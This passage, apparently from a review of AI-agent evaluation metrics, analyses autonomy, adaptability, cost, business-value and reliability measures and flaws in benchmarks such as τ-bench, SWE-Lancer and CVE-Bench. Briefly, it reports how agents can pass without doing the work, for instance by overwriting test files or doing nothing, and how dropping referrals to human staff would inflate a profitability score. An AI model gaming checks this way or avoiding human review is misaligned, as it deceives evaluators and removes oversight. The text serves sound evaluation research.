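But the count also depends on the users and the work. Anthropic found that newer users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and step in when something needs redirecting. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%).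 Many users would want an agent to stop for these reasons.

A better measure would score whether an agent asks when it should. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each. One question, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question concerns one of the gaps. Precision (P) is the share of questions that concern a gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The score, Ask-F1, combines them:

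Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that never asks has a recall of zero. Asking about everything also scores poorly, since an agent with 80% recall and 8% precision has an F1 of only 14.5%.

The agents of early 2026 did badly on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39.3%, and the three other models solved fewer. On the programming tasks, all four models solved between 67% and 85% with all the information and less than 10% when they had to ask for it. Later models also ask too little or ask the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models on computer tasks for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of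 the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that an explicit clarification phase raised phone agents' recall and task success but also led them to ask more needless questions.

Ask-F1 has a weakness, because it weights precision and recall equally. On the programming tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models (29.9%) but completed the most tasks (9.4%). It asked many irrelevant questions but resolved more gaps than either GPT model. An insurer would probably accept some needless questions to avoid a wrong denial, so it would want to weight recall more heavily.

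Evaluators can partly fix the Autonomy Index with data that AlShikh and colleagues already collect, by reporting the three kinds of intervention separately and leaving out approvals that the law or company policy requires. To fix the rest, they need a list of what the agent should have asked, which only someone who knows the task can write. The index's main flaw therefore comes from leaving the task out of its definition.

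### Adaptability

To measure the Adaptability Delta, an evaluator tests an agent on 50 tasks from a new domain, first with no examples and then with three to five. In AlShikh and colleagues' example, an agent that improves from 60% to 85% on financial forecasting scores 25 points. An agent that improved from 90% to 95% would score only 5, even though it does better than the first agent both with and without examples. An agent that was right every time without examples could not score above 0.

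Their simulated marketing results contain such a case. With examples, the "Hybrid" agent improves by 21 points, from 79% to 100%, while the weaker "ReAct" agent improves by 22, from 70% to 92%. The appendix adds an "adaptation rate", which divides the gain by the score without examples. This favors the weaker agent even more, with 31% for ReAct and 27% for Hybrid.

An alternative is to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

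normalised gain = (score with help − score without) / (100 − score without)

Hybrid's normalised gain is then 21/21, or 100%, and ReAct's is 22/30, or 73%. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw and normalised gain for agents that receive "skills", folders of instructions and scripts for a type of task. The agents' ranking changes a good deal between the two measures. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands scaffold has the highest pass rate of 18 configurations both without skills (51.5%) and with them (67.3%), but it ranks twelfth by raw gain and fifth by normalised gain.

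However, normalised gain fails near the ceiling. It is undefined for an agent that is already perfect, and if an agent gets 49 of the 50 tasks right without examples, its gain can be 100% or zero depending on a single task. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed public runs of SkillsBench, pairing results with and without skills for each task and configuration. In 259 of the 1,421 pairs, the agent passed every run without skills, so no gain was possible. A batch of runs with stronger models had more such pairs and a smaller average gain (17.0 points against 22.0). *SkillAudit* (2026) found the same ceiling in its own tests, again mostly with the stronger models. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, recommends reporting gains separately for different baseline levels, which seems safer than any single formula.

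Strong agents can gain more from skills than weak ones. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), skills produced gains of 5.8% to 19.2% under strict scoring, and models with better baselines gained more (a correlation of 0.95 or higher). Under looser scoring, the gains were nearly uniform and the correlation was 0.45. Random error can't easily explain the strong correlation, because a baseline inflated by luck shrinks the measured gain. The penalty on good agents therefore depends on how close the tasks and the scoring rule bring them to the maximum score.

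Examples can also lower scores. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples significantly lowered the scores of models specialised in reasoning, perhaps because the models put effort into matching the examples' style and format. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among older models, examples raised the score of the small Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.7 points, hardly affected most strong models and lowered the score of Claude 3 Opus by 6.8 points. A negative Adaptability Delta may mean only that an agent did not need the examples.

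Whether a user wants a high score with or without examples depends on whether they have examples to give. The difference between the two scores matters mainly to someone deciding whether good examples are worth writing. Publishing both scores would serve all these users and needs no new formula. But the raw and normalised gains both depend on more than the agent. In SkillsBench, the average gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, so a general claim about adaptability would have to specify what the agent was adapting to and what help it had.

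### Use of resources

The Cognitive Efficiency Score converts tool calls into tokens, but AlShikh and colleagues use more than one conversion rate. In their main-text example, an agent completes ten tasks with 2,000 tokens and 20 tool calls. Each call counts as 100 tokens, so the agent scores (2,000 + 20 × 100) / 10 = 400. The appendix counts each call as 1,000 tokens, which would give the same agent (2,000 + 20 × 1,000) / 10 = 2,200. Their dollar prices for Business Impact Efficiency, $0.01 per call and $0.00002 per token, imply a third rate of 500 tokens per call.

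The choice of rate can change which agent looks more efficient. Suppose a second agent completes the same ten tasks with 8,000 tokens and only 5 calls. It scores 850 at 100 tokens per call and 1,300 at 1,000 tokens per call, so it loses at the lower rate and wins at the higher one. The two agents tie at 400 tokens per call. No single rate can be right for all work, since a call to a calculator costs almost nothing and a search in a commercial database may cost dollars.

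The main text and the appendix also treat failed tasks differently. The numerator in the main text includes all tokens and calls, even those used on failed tasks, while the appendix counts only the resources used on successful tasks. Suppose agent C uses 2,000 units on each of 100 claims and completes 50, while agent D uses 2,500 units on each and completes 90. The main text's method gives totals of 200,000 units for C and 250,000 for D, while the appendix's gives 100,000 and 225,000.

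| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| All resources ÷ completed claims (main text) | 4,000 | 2,778 |
| Resources of completed claims ÷ completed claims (appendix) | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Under the appendix's rule, C is the more efficient agent, although the insurer pays far more for each claim C completes. An agent could also waste any amount on a hopeless case without lowering its score.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) fixes both faults by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the probability of success. It calculates cost in dollars from the provider's token prices plus any charges for other services, so calls don't have to be converted into tokens. If C's attempts cost $2.00 and D's cost $2.50, a correct result costs $4.00 for C and $2.78 for D. The metric rightly assigns an infinite cost to an agent that never succeeds.

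The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that failures cost nothing beyond the attempt. Neither assumption fully holds for insurance claims. An agent that misreads a clause once will probably misread it again, and the insurer can't retry a wrong decision that nobody has noticed. Estimating the cost of checking, and of the mistakes that slip through, requires knowledge of the task.

Even with a sound, task-agnostic formula such as cost-of-pass, efficiency results apply only to the tasks they were measured on. Erol and colleagues used cost-of-pass to compare models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a human expert would take over any problem the expert could solve more cheaply. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem and the reasoning model o3-mini about $0.0011, over 20 times as much. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition,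 Llama was the more expensive model, at $15.33 per problem to o3-mini's $2.03. Erol and colleagues also set the human cost separately for each set of problems, using data such as annotators' pay and contest time limits.

### Business value

Business Impact Efficiency divides the dollar value of a result by the cost of running the agent. If an agent saves $15,000 in processing costs and uses $300 of computing, it scores 50. In healthcare, the value is a saving that is already in dollars. For the other four domains, AlShikh and colleagues fix a conversion:

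- $1,000 per percentage point of audit accuracy in finance
- $800 per percentage point of conversion rate in marketing
- $150 per hour of review time saved in legal work
- $500 per percentage point of resolution rate in customer service

The score depends directly on these rates. The simulated Hybrid agent saves 39.38 hours of legal review, worth $5,907 at $150 an hour, and costs $393.88 to run, so it scores about 15. At $450 an hour, the same hours are worth $17,721 and the score is about 45. With no change in the agent's work, legal moves from its worst domain to its second best, ahead of finance at 41.15.

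Changing the legal rate multiplies every agent's legal score by the same factor, so it can't change which agent scores best on legal work, but it can change comparisons between domains and averages across them. AlShikh and colleagues say the Hybrid agent has the highest average efficiency. However, the simple averages of their published domain scores are 36.11 for the Tool-Augmented agent and 35.79 for Hybrid. The overall winner depends on the rate of $1,000 per audit point, which no business supplied. At $500, Hybrid would lead by 31.68 to 31.63.

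Hours saved grow with the number of contracts, but accuracy in percentage points doesn't grow with the number of audits. In the simulation, Hybrid's 15.12 points over 150 audits are worth $15,120 and cost $367.41. If it did 300 audits equally well, the formula would still give a value of $15,120, but the cost would double and the score would fall from 41 to about 21. Counting the audits done correctly, or the losses avoided, would fix this.

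A ratio is also a poor guide to which agent to buy. An agent that produces $100 of value for $1 scores 100, twice as much as the one that saves $15,000 for $300, though the insurer would rather gain $14,700 than $99. Subtracting the cost from the value would be better for most decisions. AlShikh and colleagues also calculate a return on investment, but it equals the ratio minus one, as a percentage, so it ranks agents in the same order.

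The cost side has the same problem as autonomy. The appendix sets the cost of each human intervention at $5. In healthcare, the Hybrid agent costs $388.24 for 200 claims, or $1.94 per claim. Its average resource use, about 2,465 token units per completed task, costs no more than 5 cents at the stated prices, so nearly all of the rest must be human oversight. An agent that stopped referring doubtful claims to staff would look far more profitable, unless the insurer also subtracted the cost of the resulting wrong decisions.

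Better arithmetic can deal with the ratio and the mismatch between percentages and volume. But a general formula can't determine the value of an audit point, a lawyer's hour or a wrong denial, because that depends on the organisation and the work.

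## Where error enters an agent's score

To report that an agent completes 84% of claims, the insurer needs a set of claims, someone to play the patients who phone in, a rule for deciding whether the agent handled each claim correctly, a scaffold to run the model in, and at least one run. Each of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Tasks and success checks

A passing score is evidence of ability only if an agent without the ability could not complete the task and the success check passes only runs that completed it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call these conditions task validity and outcome validity. They turned the conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

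A flaw in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline or a shop, lets an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing. The benchmark's designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses. The success check then tests whether the database matches its expected state, which for these tasks is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

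This also affects how to read the scores of real agents. The airline set has 50 tasks, of which 19 are impossible. An agent that passes 25 scores 50%, but if those 25 include all the impossible ones, it has completed only 6 of the 31 tasks that required a change to the database, or 19%. The insurer would have the same problem if a rejected claim looked like an untouched one in its records. Running a do-nothing agent before a real one would reveal the problem with little effort.

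Other flaws push scores up or down by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout | scores about 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | agents can overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving a task |
| WebArena | text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a language model of unchecked accuracy grades some answers | scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
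| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | live websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | one agent's score 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the output of agents that people used. The 38% on τ-bench and the 100% on SWE-Lancer are scores an agent could get without doing the work, so they are little help in estimating how far off an ordinary agent's score is. All the figures describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025.

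Fixing a faulty check can change an agent's score substantially. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one kind of database attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database had not executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

### Simulated users

Paying people to play customers is slow and expensive, so benchmarks such as τ-bench use a language model instead. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gap of nearly 9 points is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain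 it. However, these two models gave the lowest and highest success rates of the four tested as customers, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

They also had real people play the customer in 18 tasks of varied difficulty. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with a simulated customer. It succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Part of this pattern may be luck, because the difficulty levels rest on five simulated runs per task. If the agent failed all five by bad luck, it would probably do better on later attempts.

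The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points against 11.7). Chance in how the tasks were sorted can't easily explain these differences, because all the groups drew from the same 18 tasks. An insurer that tested its agent only on simulated callers would not learn that some of its customers get worse service.

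*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without objecting, where people would push back. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with real people. Using a more capable model did not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic.

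The participants also rated the service, and their ratings had little relation to whether the run passed τ-bench's automatic check. A τ-bench score is therefore a poor measure of how well customers think the agent serves them.

### Graders and agreement by chance

Where no simple rule can decide whether an agent succeeded, people or language models grade the result. A common way to check the graders is to count how often two of them agree, but the count can mislead. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of runs without looking at them. They will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two graders, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

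κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of runs, which sounds good, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and related topics and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Three language models coded the same papers independently, and their codes largely matched Caban's on which statistic each paper used, so the count is probably right. However, it doesn't estimate the rate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover the main ways in which such reporting fails. Five of the 26 had no ratings of their own to report on, and excluding them leaves 21 of 50. Caban also concludes that about 80% of the papers omit, misapply or incompletely report agreement statistics. That claim is weaker, because the four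 coders' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

Several of the 26 papers, including those that introduced τ-bench and SWE-bench, score agents with a fixed rule, such as a set of unit tests. A fixed rule always gives the same output the same score, so kappa between graders doesn't apply. The rule can still make the same mistake every time, as when one that looks for the word "approved" passes the sentence "This claim cannot be approved".

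Caban cites a study by Gurram that compared automatic graders with human graders for agents that use tools. Text matching had a kappa of 0.049 with the human graders, which is close to chance. A single language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding graders did not help. The two humans had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. The study shows that text matching can grade very badly, but each benchmark has its own grading rule, which needs to be checked separately.

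### Multiplying the losses

Caban's main proposal is a formula for how the errors from tasks, simulated users and graders combine:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match the work the benchmark should cover, V₂ is how well outcomes with simulated users match outcomes with real ones, and V₃ is how well the graders agree. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a benchmark loses 30% at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

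Such a multiplication is exact if each quantity depends only on the one before it, through a linear relationship with independent random noise. Suppose an agent's ability determines its performance on the tasks in this way, that performance determines the outcome with a simulated user, and the outcome determines the grade. The correlation between ability and grade is then the product of the three correlations between successive quantities.

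Caban's three quantities are not correlations of this kind, so nothing guarantees that their product limits the validity of the score. V₁ is one minus a distance between two mixes of tasks, V₂ is an agreement between two sets of success rates, and V₃ is an agreement between graders. A test made up entirely of dental claims would have a low V₁ because it is far from an insurer's real mix of work, but it would still rank agents correctly if those that are good at dental claims are equally good at all the others. Errors can also offset one another, as when an easy-going simulated customer raises a score and an overly strict check lowers it. Caban accepts that the formula is a conceptual model and "not a proved theorem". Caban also calculates no total for any real benchmark, because V₃ has no meaning for fixed rules and nobody has published it for the one benchmark in the comparison that partly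 uses a language model as grader.

Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Caban's V₁ of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks mistakenly uses the 38% pass rate of a do-nothing agent on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the share of impossible retail tasks at 6%, which by Caban's method gives a V₁ of 0.94. Multiplying by Caban's V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English then gives 0.83 instead of 0.55. For SWE-bench Verified, Caban starts from a report that better tests changed 41% of the leaderboard, while Zhu and colleagues give 24%. Both figures measure changes in ranking, not the share of validity lost. The formula usefully shows that three moderate problems can combine into a serious one, but 0.42 should not be reported as a measurement.

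### Scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scaffold, the software around a model, can affect an agent's score. The paper reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, each model was tested with two scaffolds. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Anyone who tested with only one scaffold would have concluded that one company's models were better at using websites, and which company would have depended on the scaffold.

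Scaffolds built for one benchmark usually score higher than a general-purpose scaffold using the same model. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Some of the errors came from faults in the evaluation setup. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer. A scaffold in τ-bench's official code contained examples from the test itself, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle,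 such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so these obstacles caused at most about 40% of the failures.

Their most widely noticed result concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may generate while working out its answer. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy than a lower one. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, about half of the combinations would come out equal or lower by chance. Several of the benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so a single score near 50% on them has a standard error of at least 7 points. The result is good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models in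 these scaffolds, but only weak evidence that it reduced their accuracy.

### Repeated runs

An agent's score varies between runs even when the tasks, scaffold and grader stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve agent configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time. An improvement of 2 or 3 points, measured from one run of each agent, may therefore be noise. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the error from the choice of tasks.

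An average also hides whether an agent succeeds on some tasks every time or on every task some of the time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a metric for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) To estimate it, an evaluator runs a task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

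pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent handles a claim correctly in 8 of 10 runs, its pass^2 on that claim is 28/45, or 62%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its runs are independent, its probability of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and never on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.90. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of agents, shows that when runs share a hidden condition that affects success, pass^k is at least as high as the single-run rate raised to the power k.

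Measured values are far above the simple power.

| Agent and tasks | One run | k | If all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail (2024) | 61% | 8 | 1.9% | 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 10.3% | 49.1% |

The GPT-4o figures are the original τ-bench results as restated in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), and the figures for the other two agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues. All three agents are much less dependable than their single-run scores suggest, but their failures cluster on certain tasks.

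The figure the insurer needs depends on its question. If it picks eight different claims at random, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 0.43 chance of getting all eight right, no matter how its failures are spread across claims. Pass^8 measures success over eight attempts at the same claim, so the insurer can use it to judge whether two patients with identical claims would get the same decision.

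Pass^k also depends on what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives agents partial credit and counts a score of 0.75 or more as a pass. Moving that threshold to values between 0.60 and 0.90 changed the ranking of models by pass^3. Kendall's correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

### Consistency and other kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of an agent's reliability. The researchers took these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an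 earlier audit had found errors in them.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the same task five times | low for all models in whether they succeed; agents choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order |
| Robustness | faults in tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | most models cope well with faults and formats; rewording still affects many |
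| Predictability | the agent rates its own confidence after finishing | stated confidence now matches success rates better; on GAIA, it separates successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | a language model looks for broken rules, such as wrong refunds | the newest models break fewer rules; serious violations are rare |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average because the average can be high despite a rare disaster.

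Their formula for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, so an agent that fails every run is perfectly consistent. They chose this deliberately to separate reliability from accuracy, but it means that readers need the completion rate to interpret the metric. Also, with only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded purely at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

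Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so another scaffold might give the same models a different profile. Their study also shows how a faulty task can distort a metric that seems unrelated to it. Agents' confidence matched their results better on the 26 clean airline tasks than on the full 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident.

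### Splitting the variance by source

An evaluator has to decide whether to spend a limited budget on more tasks, more benchmarks or more scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement, helps with that choice by splitting the variance of scores by source and then predicting how reliable the scores would be under another design.

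Suppose several models take the same benchmarks, and an analysis of their scores finds three variances (the numbers are invented):

- 4 for lasting differences between models
- 4 for the model-by-benchmark interaction, meaning that some models do better on certain benchmarks than their general level would suggest
- 16 for the residual, which is everything particular to one model on one task, including luck

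A benchmark that is hard for every model doesn't matter here, because it leaves the order unchanged. With B benchmarks of T tasks each, the generalizability coefficient is

4 / (4 + 4/B + 16/(B × T))

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the observed differences between models are exactly the lasting ones, and 0 that they are all noise.

| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
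| 5 | 100 | 4 / (4 + 0.8 + 0.032) | 0.83 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 / (4 + 0.8 + 0.016) | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.016) | 0.91 |

The second and third designs both need 1,000 tasks per model. Doubling the tasks in each benchmark gains almost nothing, because 100 tasks have already averaged out nearly all the residual. Doubling the benchmarks halves the interaction, the main source of error. More tasks would help if there were very few to begin with, since five benchmarks of five tasks each would give only 0.74.

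In *Agent Evaluation Reliability: More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix an Agent Leaderboard*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data covered nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Since many combinations were missing, they estimated the variances with a Bayesian model of whether each run passed or failed.

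The answer depended on what the leaderboard was supposed to rank. The coefficients on the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. When a model scores higher because its scaffold suits it, the advantage is a real difference between complete agents but an error in a ranking of models. A buyer of a finished agent can therefore trust the order on a given benchmark far more than someone who wants to know which model is best. But the high coefficients apply only to new tasks of the same kind, so they don't measure how well an agent would handle the insurer's claims.

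With the available scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by less than 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, where Kapoor and colleagues had seen Claude and OpenAI models do well in different scaffolds, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly the same models would rank in two scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

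Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. With the same total number of tasks, the projected coefficient was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. The full set of runs cost over $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection would achieve comparable reliability for about $19,000. They also report that using about 14 tasks per benchmark could cut the cost by 83%, to $8,144, but that design aims for a coefficient of only 0.71.

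The estimates for scaffolds are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the 0.151 on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied the same theory to four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, found a coefficient of 0.251 with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With an interval that wide, the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very good, so the paper advises against basing deployment decisions on a single safety index.

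A coefficient can also be low because the models are similar, rather than because of the benchmarks. If the variance between models in the invented example were 1 instead of 4, the first design's coefficient would fall from 0.83 to 0.55. Leaderboards of the strongest models are likely to have this problem, since those models tend to score close together.

A high coefficient also doesn't rule out the faults in tasks and checks that Zhu and colleagues found. If one model refuses requests more often than another, it will have an advantage on τ-bench's airline check in every run, and this will look like a real difference in ability in an analysis of that benchmark alone. Adding benchmarks without impossible tasks would turn the advantage into model-by-benchmark variance and shrink its effect, but adding benchmarks with the same flaw would make the wrong ranking more stable.

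## Combining metrics into one number

Even with sound tasks, good graders and enough runs, an evaluator ends up with several scores for each agent, and one agent seldom has the best score on every metric. One of the insurer's vendors may be the cheapest and another the most accurate. To rank the agents, the designer of a composite index puts the metrics on a common scale, gives each one a weight and adds up the results. The choice of scale can matter more than the weights, although people argue mostly about the weights.

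### The CLEAR index

CLEAR stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes it for companies that are choosing an agent, and tested six agents on 300 office tasks, such as customer support and data protection requests. The index uses five metrics:

- cost, in dollars per task
- latency, in seconds per task
- efficacy, the share of tasks completed
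- assurance, or policy adherence: 1 − policy violations ÷ actions to which a policy applies
- reliability, the chance of eight successes in a row on the same task (pass^8, which Mehta writes as pass@8)

The last three already run from 0 to 1, so Mehta leaves them alone. Cost and latency need converting, and for these the index uses min-max scaling:

rescaled score = (worst value − agent's value) / (worst value − best value)

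The cheapest agent in the group gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. By default each metric then has a weight of 0.2. ReAct-GPT4, for example, costs $2.87 per task in a group that ranges from $0.27 to $5.12, so it gets (5.12 − 2.87) / (5.12 − 0.27) = 0.464 for cost. Its latency score is 0.483 by the same method, and its index is

0.2 × (0.464 + 0.483 + 0.723 + 0.89 + 0.583) = 0.629

Mehta's table gives the metrics without the index, so the last column here is calculated from the others.

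| Agent | Cost | Latency | Efficacy | Policy adherence | pass^8 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | $0.27 | 3.8 s | 70.3% | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.872 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | $0.31 | 4.2 s | 68.7% | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.801 |
| Plan-Execute | $1.24 | 6.8 s | 71.9% | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.741 |
| ToolFormer | $1.89 | 5.9 s | 69.5% | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.700 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | $2.87 | 8.4 s | 72.3% | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.629 |
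| Reflexion | $5.12 | 12.7 s | 74.1% | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.453 |

Domain-Tuned is a Llama model with extra training for this kind of work. Reflexion reviews its own work and tries again, which makes it slow and expensive. It completes the most tasks but ranks last on the combined score.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Each of the five metrics has a weight of 0.2, but they affect the ranking very differently. Efficacy ranges over only 5.4 percentage points, so it can change the index by at most 0.2 × 0.054, or about 0.011. Cost always runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so it can change the index by up to 0.2.

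The weights in a sum determine how much of one metric makes up for a loss in another. One percentage point of efficacy adds 0.002 to the index, and saving a dollar per task adds 0.2 / 4.85, or 0.041. A company that uses CLEAR's default weights therefore treats saving a dollar per task as worth about 21 percentage points of efficacy. That rate follows from the prices of the six agents Mehta tested, not from a deliberate choice.

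The effective weight of a metric measures its influence on the ranking more fully, because it also takes account of how the metrics move together. Psychometricians defined it in the 1960s as

effective weight = covariance of (weight × metric) with the index / variance of the index

The effective weights add up to 100%. For the six agents they come out as follows.

| Metric | Weight in the formula | Largest effect on the index | Effective weight |
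|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 20% | 0.200 | 51.0% |
| Latency | 20% | 0.200 | 49.0% |
| Efficacy | 20% | 0.011 | −2.2% |
| Assurance | 20% | 0.022 | −0.5% |
| Reliability | 20% | 0.041 | 2.6% |

For these six agents, CLEAR in practice measures how cheap and fast an agent is. Efficacy has a negative effective weight because the agents that complete more tasks tend to cost more, and cost determines the ranking. The correlation between the index and efficacy is −0.80. These figures describe how the formula ranks this group, but six agents are too few to conclude much about agents in general.

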